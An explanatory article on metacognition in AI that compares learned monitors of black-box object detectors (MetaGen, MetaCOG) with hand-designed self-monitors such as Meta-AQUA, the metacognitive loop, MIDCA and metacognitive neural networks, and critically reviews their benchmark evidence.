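# Metacognition in artificial intelligence: learning a model of one's own perception or building a fixed self-monitor

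## What metacognition is and why machines might need it

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive processes. The term comes from psychology, where it covers, for example, a student's sense that they have not understood a chapter and their decision to reread it. Researchers in artificial intelligence use it to describe one process tracking or regulating another process, such as one that recognises objects in pictures.

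*Learning a metacognition for object perception* (Berke, Belledonne and Jara-Ettinger, 2020) illustrates the need for metacognition with a short video. An object detector, a program that lists the objects it finds in an image, processes ten frames of a person riding a motorcycle. In some frames it reports a car that isn't there, and in others it misses the motorcycle or the rider. Its training is over and nobody supplies the right answers, so it would need some other way to identify which of its reports are likely to be wrong.

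Knowing what errors an object detector tends to make can change what we conclude from its reports. Suppose the detector reports a car in six of ten frames and a motorcycle in four. If we accept any object reported in more than half the frames, we conclude that there is a car and no motorcycle. Someone who had worked with this detector for a week might know that it reports nonexistent cars in every street scene and often misses motorcycles, and would conclude from the same reports that there is a motorcycle and no car.

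### Misses, false alarms and the right answer

A percept is the list of labels the detector produces for one frame. The ground truth is the correct list, which here is a motorcycle and a rider but no car. The miss rate for motorcycles is the probability that the detector fails to report a motorcycle that is present, and the false-alarm rate for cars is how often it reports a car when there is none. *MetaCOG* (Berke, Azerbayev and colleagues, 2021), a later paper from the same group, calls such false reports hallucinations.

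Suppose the detector misses a motorcycle 60% of the time and falsely reports one 5% of the time, while for cars the miss rate is 10% and the false-alarm rate is 50%. Assume also that errors in different frames are independent. If a motorcycle is present, the chance of motorcycle reports in four particular frames and none in the other six is $0.4^4 \times 0.6^6$. If there is no motorcycle, it is $0.05^4 \times 0.95^6$, which is about 260 times smaller. The chance of car reports in six particular frames and none in the other four is $0.9^6 \times 0.1^4$ if a car is present and $0.5^{10}$ if not, so these reports are about 18 times as likely without a car. Unless cars are much more common than motorcycles to begin with, the system should therefore reject the car, even though it was reported in more frames.

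Anyone with the ground truth for enough videos can calculate a detector's error rates by counting its errors. This group's two models, MetaGen (2020) and its successor MetaCOG, estimate those rates without the ground truth. They also treat the detector as a black box, using its outputs without access to its internal computation. They can therefore monitor a detector built by someone else who won't share how it works.

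### The two-level scheme

The developmental psychologist John Flavell set out metacognition as a field of study in a 1979 article. He distinguished metacognitive knowledge, such as knowing that one is bad with names, from metacognitive experiences, such as suddenly feeling that one no longer follows a conversation. In an object detector, the information that it detects motorcycles poorly would be metacognitive knowledge, while low confidence about a car in a particular video frame is closer to a metacognitive experience.

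Most later work on metacognition in machines borrows its structure from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), which concerns how people learn and recall. It splits cognition into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which monitors and regulates the object level. Nelson and Narens took the terms from mathematics and philosophy, where Hilbert had spoken of metamathematics and Carnap of metalanguage. Monitoring sends information up to the meta level and changes its picture of the object level. Control sends instructions down to start, continue, alter or stop something at the object level. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

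The meta level contains a model of the object level, but the object level has no model of the meta level. Control by itself gives the meta level no information about the object level, so monitoring is also needed. Nelson and Narens call a mechanism that monitors without control "spylike", and give the example of a time traveller who may watch history but not affect it. In the motorcycle case, the detector is the object level, and monitoring means passing its ten percepts to a second process. Control could mean removing the car from the final list, running the detector again from another camera angle, or retraining the detector.

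The monitor in the scheme does not have to be accurate. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens report, students were told to study each item until they were sure they would get everything right on an upcoming test. They recalled 49%. Their judgement of their own learning was badly off, but it still determined when they stopped studying. Nelson and Narens therefore treat introspection like a telescope, as an instrument whose distortions should be measured. They still think it is important because a system may act on the results.

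Most detectors attach a confidence score to each label, but the score alone doesn't establish that a detector has metacognition. Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012), in *Metacognition*, distinguish second-order behaviour, which is a decision about another decision, from metarepresentation, which is a representation of the system itself. A confidence report is second-order behaviour, but it can come from the same evidence as the choice, without any metarepresentation. For example, a blurry patch of pixels can yield both "car" and "60% sure". By contrast, the statement "This detector reports cars that are not there half the time" describes the detector itself, and no single frame contains that information. Fleming and colleagues treat whether people's confidence judgements need metarepresentation as an empirical question. They note that brain damage can impair people's judgements about their performance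 while leaving the performance intact, which suggests at least some separate representation.

None of this implies that a machine with a monitor is conscious. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026) defines metacognition in AI by function alone, as the capacity to monitor, evaluate, control and adapt one's own activity. It also requires that a later step be able to use the monitor's output. By this definition, an uncertainty estimate that no later step can use is a diagnostic, not metacognition.

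### The case for a meta level in machines

Advocates of metacognition in machines start with the errors a trained system makes on data unlike what it learned from. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, note that many video analysis systems use detectors trained on still photographs, and that these detectors can find a car in one frame, miss it in the next, and then find it again. They estimate that a fleet of Tesla cars takes in over a hundred times more images in a day than the largest image dataset of the time contained, so no labelled sample could cover everything the cars encounter. Wei, Shakarian and colleagues (2024) begin their argument in *Metacognitive AI* with a robot in South Korea that mistook a man for a box and crushed him to death.

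A second complaint is that these systems do not flag their own errors. Uncertainty scores catch some, but Kang and colleagues found many errors that the model had made with high confidence, some of them in the top tenth of its outputs by confidence. A monitor that flags only low-confidence outputs would miss these. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) describes language models' tendency to make up an answer instead of indicating that they lack one, though it acknowledges that the best models of the time had rudimentary forms of metacognition. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) argues that language models do carry informative signals about their own reliability but may fail to use them when choosing what to do. As with Nelson and Narens's spy, better monitoring alone would not solve this problem.

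The third part of the case concerns effort. People decide how long to study and when to ask for help. Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper accepted for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, call the corresponding methods in AI "surprisingly rudimentary". Practical limits such as cost normally fix how much computation a model spends on an answer, whatever the difficulty of the question. They propose a controller $\pi$ that picks a mode of operation $c_i$ for each input $x_i$, for instance a small fast detector for an empty road and a large slow one for a crowded junction. In slightly simplified form, the system should minimise

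$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\left[\text{loss}(x_i, c_i) + \alpha\,\text{cost}(c_i)\right] + \beta\,\lVert\pi\rVert .$$

The loss measures mistakes on the task, the cost measures the resources used to run the chosen mode, and $\lVert\pi\rVert$ is the overhead of the controller itself. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the last two terms. An ordinary system is the special case in which the controller always picks the same mode and has no overhead. The best possible controller can therefore never score worse than the best single mode, but it may not score better. Chuprov and colleagues leave the question of when a controller's benefits outweigh its overhead to future work.

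Less of this programme exists than the arguments for it might suggest. In *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, Shakarian (2026), one of the field's advocates, finds that most working systems correct the outputs of perception or of language models, while very little work addresses the control of resources. The survey also notes that a monitor can detect errors very accurately without improving overall accuracy, because knowing that a label is wrong does not reveal which label is right. This is a problem when there are many labels to choose from. It hardly arises for the motorcycle video, where each object is either there or not, so rejecting the car report already gives the right answer. A system can also be accurate overall even when its monitor raises many false alarms. Shakarian cites a system for language models in which fewer than half of the monitor's alarms were genuine (a precision of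 0.488), but overall accuracy reached 0.877 because a false alarm merely sent the problem to a stronger model.

Chuprov and colleagues' demonstration is modest compared with their thesis. It uses federated learning, in which many parties train a shared model without pooling their data and a central server combines their updates. Twenty clients trained a classifier of retinal scans, four of them on data with every label flipped, and the server used one of six aggregation methods to deal with bad updates. The methods differed considerably in how reliably they excluded the four. The experiment ranks these monitors against one another but does not measure what a monitor adds compared with spending the same effort on the classifier.

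### Why not just build a better detector?

A sceptic would argue that if a detector misses motorcycles, it should be trained on more motorcycles. Berke and colleagues describe this as the typical approach: change the architecture or the training set to reduce errors. This fixes the problem in the detector itself, without a second model. A second model takes extra resources to run and can also fail, as Chuprov and colleagues concede of monitors that learn to predict errors. Every improvement in the detector also leaves fewer errors for the monitor to correct.

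Chuprov and colleagues take up three versions of the objection. One is that computing power will keep getting cheaper, so rationing it carefully is wasted work. They answer that using less of it has economic and environmental value anyway, and that reasoning about uncertainty should make a system more robust at any scale. The first point is sound, but they give no evidence for the second. Another version is that a system can generate several answers and have a verifier select the best, without planning its effort in advance. Their reply to this is good for some uses, because generating many answers multiplies the computation needed, and a vehicle in traffic may not have time for it.

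The last version of the objection is that AI already does metacognition under other names. Proponents of metacognition largely agree, and ask for a common theory. The objection has some force because the term is used so broadly. The uses of "metacognitive" that Ji and colleagues collect from current research include prompting techniques, planning document searches, confidence calibration, control over tool use, and memory for past attempts. A general argument for metacognition cannot support all of these equally.

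The sceptic is probably right when a system's owner can retrain it and has correct answers to train it on. But if a closed detector goes wrong on streets unlike those it learned from, its buyer can't retrain it and has no correct answers. The buyer has only the percepts and whatever can be learned from them. Berke and colleagues present their approach as a complement to improving the detector, and it has most to offer in this situation.

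### Fixed or learned, training or correction

The designer of a monitor faces two choices that discussions often conflate. The first is whether the monitor is fixed or learned. In a fixed monitor, the designer writes the measures and rules, though some thresholds may adjust themselves. In a learned monitor, the system estimates from experience how the object level behaves. The second choice is whether the monitor guides the training of the object level or leaves the object level unchanged and corrects its finished outputs.

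The flickering car shows that the choices are separate. Kang and colleagues let programmers write short checks, called model assertions, on a model's outputs. One such check fires when a car appears in the first and third frames of a sequence but is missing from the second. Its content is entirely fixed, because a person noticed the fault and wrote the rule. None of the assertions in the study took more than 60 lines of code, and between 88% and 100% of their alarms were correct. When the rule fires, the system can fill in the missing car from the neighbouring frames and use the result either to correct the output or as a training label. Labels of this sort improved the models by up to 46% in relative terms, with no further human labelling.

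Like a fixed monitor, a learned one can both correct a system's output and help train the system. MetaCOG estimates a detector's error rates and uses them to correct the detector's reports. Berke and colleagues also trained one of their detectors on the corrected reports, which improved its performance.

| | Guides training | Corrects finished outputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed content** | Metacognitive neural networks; labels from model assertions (Kang and colleagues) | Filling in the flickering car (Kang and colleagues) |
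| **Learned content** | Retraining a detector on MetaCOG's inferences (Berke and colleagues) | MetaGen (Berke and colleagues) and MetaCOG (Berke and colleagues) |

Berke's group contrasts its own work with the metacognitive neural networks in the first cell, which are classifiers in which designer-written rules steer the learning. The MetaGen paper describes that earlier research as "engineering an inflexible metacognition to guide a system's learning" and proposes a metacognition that the system learns instead. In the MetaCOG paper, Berke and colleagues distinguish engineering a monitor to guide training from learning one to correct the outputs of a trained network. Both contrasts compare the top-left cell of the table with the bottom-right, so the monitor's job and the source of its content change together. If a learned corrector did better than a fixed training guide, the advantage might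 come from the learning or from working on finished outputs, where even a hand-written rule about flickering cars helps somewhat. Isolating the contribution of learning requires keeping the monitor's job the same and changing only the source of its content.

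## Self-monitoring designed by hand in symbolic AI

Fixed monitors have a much longer history than learned ones, mostly in symbolic AI, where a program stores its knowledge as explicit statements and rules that a person can read. *Metacognition in computation* (Cox, 2005), published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, reviews this work. Berke and colleagues cite the review in the MetaGen paper to support the claim that the subject is important.

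Cox dates the interest in self-monitoring back to the founders of AI and reviews findings from both psychology and computer science, including negative ones. Many programs in this tradition keep a trace, a record of their own reasoning steps. A program can use its trace to work out which step caused a mistake, choose what to learn next, save effort on familiar problems, or get out of a loop.

### Meta-AQUA and its library of failures

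*Introspective multistrategy learning* (Cox and Ram, 1999) describes one of these programs, Cox's own Meta-AQUA, which reads short computer-generated stories and tries to explain why the characters act as they do. In one story, a police dog barks at a vase. This is an anomaly because, according to the program's stored knowledge, dogs bark only at living things that threaten them. A threat is the only explanation for barking in the program's memory, so it guesses that the vase threatened the dog. Later in the story, the program reads that the dog barked because it detected marijuana in the vase.

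The program now has an expected explanation and a different actual one. A short hand-written procedure sorts such mismatches into types. This one is a contradiction, whereas an impasse would mean the program had looked for an explanation and found none. Meta-AQUA uses the type to search a library of failure patterns, each a small causal diagram of one way reasoning goes wrong. The matching pattern describes a reasoner applying an old explanation to a new situation. Meta-AQUA compares this pattern with the trace and identifies three faults: the definition of barking is too narrow, the correct explanation was missing from memory, and the program retrieved the threat explanation where it didn't apply.

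Each pattern lists things to learn. A planner of the kind AI researchers used for stacking toy blocks turns the list into a sequence of learning algorithms. The order matters because Meta-AQUA files its explanations under features of the concept "barking", so broadening the concept after filing the new explanation would make the filing out of date. The program therefore first extends barking to inanimate objects, then generalises the new explanation to other dogs and containers, and finally refiles both explanations so that it retrieves each in the right cases. When a dog in a later story barks at a refrigerator, Meta-AQUA predicts contraband before the story mentions any.

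Cox and Ram tested the program on 166 stories in six runs. It scored one point for posing a question about an odd or interesting event, another for giving any answer, and a third if the researcher judged the answer correct. It averaged 93.7 points per run with planned repairs, 76.0 with repairs run in random order, and 46.7 without learning. On one story, random order did worse than no learning. Both learning versions diagnosed their failures with the same patterns, so the gap between their scores shows the value of planning the repairs but not how much the diagnosis contributes.

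### The metacognitive loop

Meta-AQUA needs a causal account of each failure before it can respond. In *Logic, self-awareness and self-improvement* (2005), Michael Anderson, Don Perlis and their collaborators propose a less demanding approach, a "metacognitive loop" that notes when something is amiss, assesses it, and guides a response into place. Schmill, Oates and colleagues observe in *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems* that people easily notice when a machine has stopped doing its job because they have explicit expectations of it. Machines usually lack such expectations, and the loop supplies them.

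The group added the loop to a program that takes typed orders for moving trains. When a user asked the original program to send "the Metro" to Boston, it could only respond that it was unable to process the request. The new version identifies "Metro" as the unknown word and prompts the user for its meaning. Once the user explains that "Metro" is another name for the Metroliner, the program carries out the order.

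Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006), in *The metacognitive loop I*, tested the idea more systematically on Q-learning, a method by which a program learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. For every situation $s$ and action $a$ the learner stores a value $Q(s,a)$. After taking the action, receiving a reward $r$ and arriving in a new situation $s'$, it updates the value:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\right).$$

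Here $\alpha$ sets how fast new experience overrides old, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Anderson and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and $\gamma$ to 0.9. The learner takes the action with the highest value, but 5% of the time it moves at random to explore.

The learner moved around an 8-by-8 grid with rewards in two opposite corners, worth for example 25 and 5, or 10 and −10. After reaching either corner, it started again from a random square. It had 10,000 moves to learn the grid, and then the researchers abruptly changed the rewards. They tried 22 changes, running each 20 times, and measured performance over the next 10,000 moves as the average reward per move divided by the best possible average.

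They also graded how drastic each change was:

$$D_p = \frac{T}{16} + 3V^{+} + V^{-},$$

where $T$ is the number of squares from which the best direction changes, $V^{+}$ is 1 if a penalty became a reward, and $V^{-}$ is 1 if a reward became a penalty. Swapping 10 and −10 alters the best direction everywhere and scores 8. Swapping 19 and 21 scores 0. Without a monitor, the learner did worse the more drastic the change, with a correlation of −0.85.

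The simplest monitor discards everything the learner has learned after three unexpected rewards in a row. A more sensitive one also counts an anomaly when a reward takes three times as long as expected to arrive, or when average reward falls to 85% of its expected level. Two variants keep the learned values and temporarily increase exploration. The most elaborate monitor gives each anomaly between one and four points. For example, a penalty that has become a reward gets four, and a reward that has only grown gets one. If three anomalies total more than seven points, the monitor discards everything the learner has learned. Otherwise, it increases exploration in proportion to the total.

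| Monitor | Response after three anomalies | Score over all moves after the change | Score over the last 2,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Simple | Start again from nothing | 0.545 | – |
| Sensitive | Start again from nothing | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| Sensitive | Explore 80% of the time for 2,000 moves | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| Sensitive | Explore 80% of the time, falling to 5% over 2,000 moves | 0.526 | 0.66 |
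| Elaborate | Start again or explore more, depending on severity | 0.567 | – |

On average, the best monitor improved the overall score by about 7%, and two of the five made it worse. The simple monitor's advantage grew with the size of the change, but after a trivial change like swapping 19 and 21, it discarded a nearly correct policy and had to relearn it. The sensitive monitor sometimes went through three or four policies in a single run. Steady exploration had the worst overall score and the best final one, because exploring lowers the score early and raises it later. Over a longer period, it might have had the best overall score too.

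Anderson and colleagues give a condition for when a loop helps. Leaving aside the cost of running it, performance improves if

$$D \times V > F \times I,$$

where $D$ is the number of real changes detected, $V$ the average gain from responding to one, $F$ the number of false alarms, and $I$ the average cost of responding to a false alarm. The elaborate monitor was an attempt to improve this balance after the simpler ones had shown their weaknesses. It faced the same 22 changes that had exposed those weaknesses, so its score of 0.567 may be somewhat flattering.

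The loop's expected reward and expected waiting time come from the learner's experience so far. The loop is still a fixed monitor because its designers chose which quantities to track, how large a deviation counts as an anomaly, and how to respond to one.

### MIDCA's second cycle

In *Perpetual Self-Aware Cognitive Agents* (2005), Cox joined an introspective learner to a planner. He argued that more limited efforts had failed because they did not fully combine cognition and metacognition with behaviour. The metacognitive integrated dual-cycle architecture (MIDCA) takes this integration further. *Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021) presents its version of MIDCA as the group's first complete implementation of the metacognitive cycle.

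At the object level, MIDCA perceives the world, interprets what it perceives, checks whether it has achieved its goals, commits to a new goal if necessary, makes a plan and acts. After each of these phases, the meta level runs its own full cycle. It reads the trace, looks for discrepancies, explains them, forms a goal and plans how to reach it. Its goals for the object level are to switch to another method of reasoning, change the goals the system is pursuing, or learn something.

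The meta level's expectations are triples, $(s_i, a_i, s_{i+1})$, where $s_i$ is the content of memory before a mental step $a_i$, and $s_{i+1}$ is the content after it. One triple requires that if memory contains a goal before the planning step, it contains a plan afterwards. Cox and colleagues give the example of a gardening agent that sprays herbicide on invasive plants and kills the native ones beside them. The object level detects that something has gone wrong but can't explain it, because its model of spraying leaves out the effect on neighbouring plants. The missing explanation violates the triple that requires one after the explaining step. The meta level then retrieves a stored failure pattern, much as Meta-AQUA does, to explain this failure and form a goal to remove its cause.

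These expectations are very general because they refer only to the form of a step's output, so a wrong explanation satisfies the triple as well as a right one. Cox and colleagues note that if the agent had seen another gardener spraying nearby, it could have produced an explanation and no metacognitive failure would have occurred. The other gardener is to blame in their example, but the explanation would satisfy the triple even if he were not. Similarly, an object detector that returns a list of labels for every frame would pass such a check no matter how many of the labels were false.

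### What hand-written rules do well

A programmer can read, trace and repair a monitor of this kind. Cox and Ram argue that explicit structures make a system easier to modify and maintain, and that this applies to a program's knowledge of its own reasoning as much as to its knowledge of the world. If Meta-AQUA misdiagnoses a failure, a programmer can see from the trace which pattern matched and correct it. If the grid-world monitor discards policies too readily, a programmer can change the threshold. A learned miss rate for motorcycles is also easy to read, so this is mainly an advantage over monitors that are neural networks.

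Hand-written rules also work from the first case. The train program can ask about "Metro" the first time the word appears. In the run that Cox and Ram describe most fully, Meta-AQUA learned a new explanation from the first story and answered a question correctly in the second. The version with randomly ordered repairs gave no correct answer until the tenth story, and the version without learning gave none until the twenty-first. A monitor that has to estimate a detector's error rates has only its initial assumptions at first.

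Anderson and colleagues add that monitoring a system is easier than modelling everything that might change around it, because the system is small compared with the world and its performance measures are known. The version of the loop they tested needed almost no extra computation. They think it is especially useful where a deployed system cannot safely keep learning or experimenting. With the loop, such a system can follow its best policy until an expectation fails, while an ordinary reinforcement learner has to keep making random moves in case the world has changed.

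### The need for foresight

The weakness is that the designer has to foresee how the system will fail. Cox and Ram acknowledge that a system like theirs needs a library of patterns covering the range of errors possible in its task. The version they tested diagnosed only missing or faulty knowledge and poor filing in memory. It did not yet handle badly chosen goals, flawed reasoning strategies or faulty input, which their taxonomy also includes.

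Anderson and colleagues make much the same criticism of conventional engineering, in which designers try to build in a solution to every likely problem. They describe a robot in a race run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, that drove into a fence its sensors couldn't detect. It kept trying to go forward until its operators shut it down to save the motors. In another example, mission control commanded a satellite to turn towards a distant star but forgot to include the command to turn back. The satellite's dish then pointed away from Earth, so it couldn't receive further commands until its orbit brought it into position months later.

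Defenders of the loop reply that such foresight is unnecessary. In *The Metacognitive Loop*, Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues agree that nobody can prepare a fix for every possible failure, but argue that a finite set of strategies for handling anomalies is enough. A system that can't tell what is wrong can still ask for help, try something else or retreat to a safe state. The robot could have detected the problem without any concept of a fence if it had expected running its motors to move it forward.

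This approach handles responding to failures well, but it is weaker at detecting them. The designer still has to choose the expectations, and the monitor will miss any failure that violates none of them. In the grid world, for example, when a penalty turns into a reward, the learner has already learned to avoid that corner, so it rarely goes there and may take a long time to register the change. Similarly, in the motorcycle video, a rule against flickering catches a car that vanishes for one frame but misses a nonexistent car that the detector reports in every frame. Catching the nonexistent car may require knowing that this particular detector reports cars that aren't there, and a designer who has never seen it make mistakes can't build that knowledge into the monitor.

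### A scattered field

Researchers still build monitors of this kind. In *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025) systematically reviewed 36 architectures that keep a lasting record of their own processing, in forms ranging from symbolic traces to numerical measures of arousal. They think these records could improve adaptability, explainability and overall performance, but find that many designers borrow directly from human psychology instead of building on earlier architectures, and so repeatedly reinvent the same things. Terminology varies between groups, and the field has no shared standards or benchmarks. Meta-AQUA's points for story questions and the grid-world learner's fraction of the best possible reward have no common scale, and each experiment compares a system only with altered versions of itself.

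## Neural networks whose training is steered by fixed rules

Meta-AQUA diagnoses its mistakes from a written trace of its reasoning. A neural network leaves no such trace, so its monitor has to work with numbers. From about 2011, Suresh and his colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore built a family of small networks with such monitors. For each training example, the monitor compares the network's answer with the correct one and applies hand-written rules to determine whether and how the network learns from that example.

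Berke and colleagues cite two networks of this kind as examples of engineered monitors: a classifier by Sateesh Babu and Suresh, and McFIS, by Subramanian, Suresh and Sundararajan. They acknowledge that both showed promise for improving accuracy.

Subramanian, Savitha and Suresh (2013), in *A Complex-Valued Neuro-Fuzzy Inference System and its Learning Mechanism*, argue that standard algorithms treat all examples as equally informative and learn them in whatever order they arrive. The network therefore keeps adjusting to examples it already handles well. This wastes time and can cause over-training, in which a network fits the quirks of its training examples and does worse on new ones. To address this, the researchers borrow Nelson and Narens's two levels and use the meta level to control what the network learns, when and how.

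### A network that grows during training

The simplest version is McNN, which Sateesh Babu and Suresh (2012) introduced in *Meta-cognitive Neural Network for classification problems in a sequential learning framework*. Its object level is a radial basis function network, a classifier with a single hidden layer. Each hidden unit has a centre, which is a point in the space of possible inputs, and responds most strongly to inputs near that point. Patel, Labana and colleagues (2020), who used McNN to recognise human actions in video, set out its formulas in *Histogram of Oriented Gradient-Based Fusion of Features for Human Action Recognition*. Unit $k$, with centre $\mu_k$ and width $\sigma_k$, responds to an input $x$ with

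$$\phi_k(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-\mu_k\rVert^2}{\sigma_k^2}\right).$$

This is a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve. The response is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 with distance. The network has one output per class, and each output is a weighted sum of the responses:

$$\hat{y}_j = \alpha_{j0} + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{jk}\,\phi_k(x).$$

Suppose the network has to tell patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, using measurements from brain scans. It has two outputs, one for "patient" and one for "healthy". The target is 1 for the correct class and −1 for the other, so a patient's scan has the target $(1, -1)$. Each hidden unit belongs to one class and works roughly like a stored typical case. A scan close to several "patient" units will usually get a high first output.

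The monitor adds hidden units during training when the rules require them, so the designer doesn't set their number in advance.

### The monitor's four measures

For each training example, the monitor calculates four quantities. The first is the predicted label, the class with the highest output:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_j \hat{y}_j.$$

Another is the maximum hinge error, $E$, which measures how far the outputs fall short of their targets:

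$$E = \max_j |e_j|, \qquad e_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } y_j\hat{y}_j > 1,\\ \hat{y}_j - y_j & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The top line of the definition sets the error to 0 when an output overshoots the target in the right direction. For example, an output of 1.4 for a target of 1 has no error, whereas an ordinary squared error would penalise the overshoot even though the answer is correct.

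The monitor also calculates the network's confidence in the correct class $c$. It clips that class's output to lie between −1 and 1, then rescales it to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{p}(c \mid x) = \frac{\min(1, \max(-1, \hat{y}_c)) + 1}{2}.$$

An output of 0.8 therefore always counts as 90% confidence. The formula doesn't include how often the network has been right when it produced such an output, so the figure may be badly calibrated.

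The remaining measure is class-wise significance, which despite its name is a test of novelty. It is the average response to the example among the $K_c$ hidden units that belong to the correct class:

$$\psi_c = \frac{1}{K_c}\sum_{k=1}^{K_c}\phi(x, \mu_k^c).$$

If a patient's scan is far from every "patient" unit, $\psi_c$ is close to 0 and the monitor classifies the scan as novel. Because $\psi_c$ is an average, it can be misleading when a class has many scattered units. A scan that lies exactly on one of ten "patient" units but far from the other nine scores about 0.1, so it can look novel.

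### Four actions and a worked example

The monitor then takes one of four actions:

- It deletes the example if the predicted label is correct and the confidence is above a threshold, because the example is redundant.
- It adds a hidden unit if the predicted label is wrong, $E$ is above a growth threshold and the example is novel.
- It updates the network's existing parameters if the predicted label is correct but $E$ is above an update threshold.
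- Otherwise, it keeps the example for later.

In this example, four patient scans each have the target $(1, -1)$. The confidence threshold is 0.9, the update threshold is 0.5 and the growth threshold is 1.3.

| Output | Predicted class | Confidence in "patient" | $E$ | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.95, −0.9) | Patient | 0.975 | 0.1 | Delete the example |
| (0.3, −0.4) | Patient | 0.65 | 0.7 | Update the weights |
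| (−0.4, 0.5) | Healthy | 0.30 | 1.5 | Add a unit, if the example is novel |
| (0.7, −0.7) | Patient | 0.85 | 0.3 | Keep it for later |

The network classifies the scan in the top row correctly and confidently, so learning from it would add little. Its answer for the second scan is right but weak. The first output misses its target by 0.7 and the second by 0.6, so $E$ is 0.7 and the monitor adjusts the weights. The network gets the third scan wrong by a wide margin. If no "patient" unit is nearby, adjusting the existing units may not help much, so the monitor adds one. The network's output for the last scan is too uncertain for the monitor to delete the scan, but not wrong enough to justify an update. The monitor sets the scan aside for fine-tuning once the network has learned the larger distinctions.

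Patel and colleagues set the growth threshold between 1.2 and 1.5 and the update threshold between 0.3 and 0.8. $E$ is always above 1 when the network misclassifies an example, because either the correct class has a negative output or a wrong class has a positive one. A growth threshold of 1 would therefore let every misclassified novel example add a unit, and the network could become very large. A threshold of 2 would allow almost no growth. An update threshold near 0 makes the network learn from nearly every example, and one near 1 makes it ignore nearly all the examples it classifies correctly.

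Under these rules, the network doesn't always learn from a mistake right away. An output of $(-0.1, 0.2)$ for a patient is wrong, so the monitor can't delete the example or use it for an update. But $E$ is only 1.2, which is too low to add a unit, so the example goes into the reserve.

*Sequential Projection-Based Metacognitive Learning in a Radial Basis Function Network* (Babu and Suresh, 2013) describes PBL-McRBFN, the classifier that Berke and colleagues cite. PBL-McRBFN builds on McNN, and solves directly for the output weights that minimise the hinge error instead of adjusting them over many steps. When it adds a unit, it checks for overlap with other classes, since a wide "patient" unit placed among healthy scans would create new mistakes. It also uses "pseudosamples" to preserve what it learned from earlier examples, so that a new unit does not fit the latest example at their expense.

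### McFIS and its readable rules

McFIS applies the same idea to a neuro-fuzzy system, a neural network whose hidden units people can read as if-then rules. The condition in a fuzzy rule, such as "if the day is hot, electricity use is high", can be partly true. Each Gaussian unit supplies a rule's condition, "if the input is close to this centre", and its output weights supply the conclusion.

Subramanian and Suresh presented an early version of McFIS in *A meta-cognitive sequential learning algorithm for neuro-fuzzy inference system*. Its monitor uses two measures: the error on the current example and "spherical potential", a novelty measure like McNN's that depends on how strongly the existing rules respond. *A Comparative Study* (2018), which tests McFIS on predicting the energy use of buildings, lists three actions: delete the example, learn from it or reserve it. Learning can mean adding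 a rule, adjusting the existing ones or pruning a rule.

### Benchmark results and what produced them

Babu and Suresh tested PBL-McRBFN on standard classification problems from a public collection at the University of California, Irvine, and found that it did significantly better than published results. They also tested it on two collections of brain scans from different populations, the Open Access Series of Imaging Studies and the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, and concluded that it could cope with a change in the data. Sateesh Babu, Suresh and Mahanand (2013) applied the classifier to magnetic resonance images in *Alzheimer's disease detection using a projection based learning meta-cognitive RBF network*. The early version of McFIS did better than existing algorithms on four regression problems, where the answer is a number, and eight classification problems.

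All these tests compare complete systems. PBL-McRBFN has a monitor, but it also differs from its competitors in how it sets its weights and chooses its size, and any of these differences could account for a better score. In a later test, Patel and colleagues gave features extracted from videos to McNN, an ordinary neural network, a support vector machine (a widely used type of classifier) and others. They concluded that McNN did best, and reported a gain of 1% over earlier methods on a dataset of 101 kinds of action. But McNN and the ordinary network also build their hidden layers differently, so the monitor may not be the reason McNN did better.

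To isolate the monitor's contribution, researchers need to train the same network with and without it. Subramanian and colleagues did this with a close relative of McFIS. Their network uses complex numbers, which suit data such as wind because one number can hold both speed and direction. The monitor measures an answer's errors in magnitude and in phase, which for wind is the direction. It deletes an example when both errors are below very low thresholds, learns from it when both are above a second pair of thresholds, and otherwise keeps it for the next pass through the data.

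On an artificial problem with 3,000 training examples and 15 rules in each network, the monitor cut training time by 36%, from 8,962 seconds to 5,708. The error on new examples also fell slightly, from 0.034 to 0.030. On a wind forecasting problem with 500 hours of training data, the error fell by about 20%, from 0.105 to 0.084.

The gains in classification were smaller. The table gives accuracy on eight problems, with the number of rules in brackets and a support vector machine for comparison.

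| Problem | Support vector machine | Network without monitor | Network with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 96.2% | 97.1% (4) | 98.1% (5) |
| Image segments | 91.4% | 92.9% (35) | 92.9% (35) |
| Vehicles | 70.6% | 73.7% (70) | 74.1% (80) |
| Glass fragments | 70.5% | 79.1% (70) | 80.0% (70) |
| Liver disorders | 68.2% | 76.2% (20) | 76.2% (20) |
| Ionosphere radar | 90.2% | 92.0% (8) | 94.2% (11) |
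| Breast cancer | 94.2% | 97.1% (8) | 97.4% (10) |
| Diabetes | 76.4% | 80.0% (25) | 80.0% (25) |

The network had most of its advantage over the support vector machine even without the monitor. The monitor improved accuracy on five problems and made no difference on three. For the flowers and the glass fragments, the improvement was one more correct answer out of 105. In four of the five cases, the monitored network also had more rules, and the extra rules alone could explain the gain.

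Subramanian and colleagues ranked seven methods on each problem and compared their average ranks. The average ranks of the two versions of their network differed by 0.87, less than the 2.48 needed for statistical significance. With eight problems, the test could detect only large differences, so a small real benefit remains possible.

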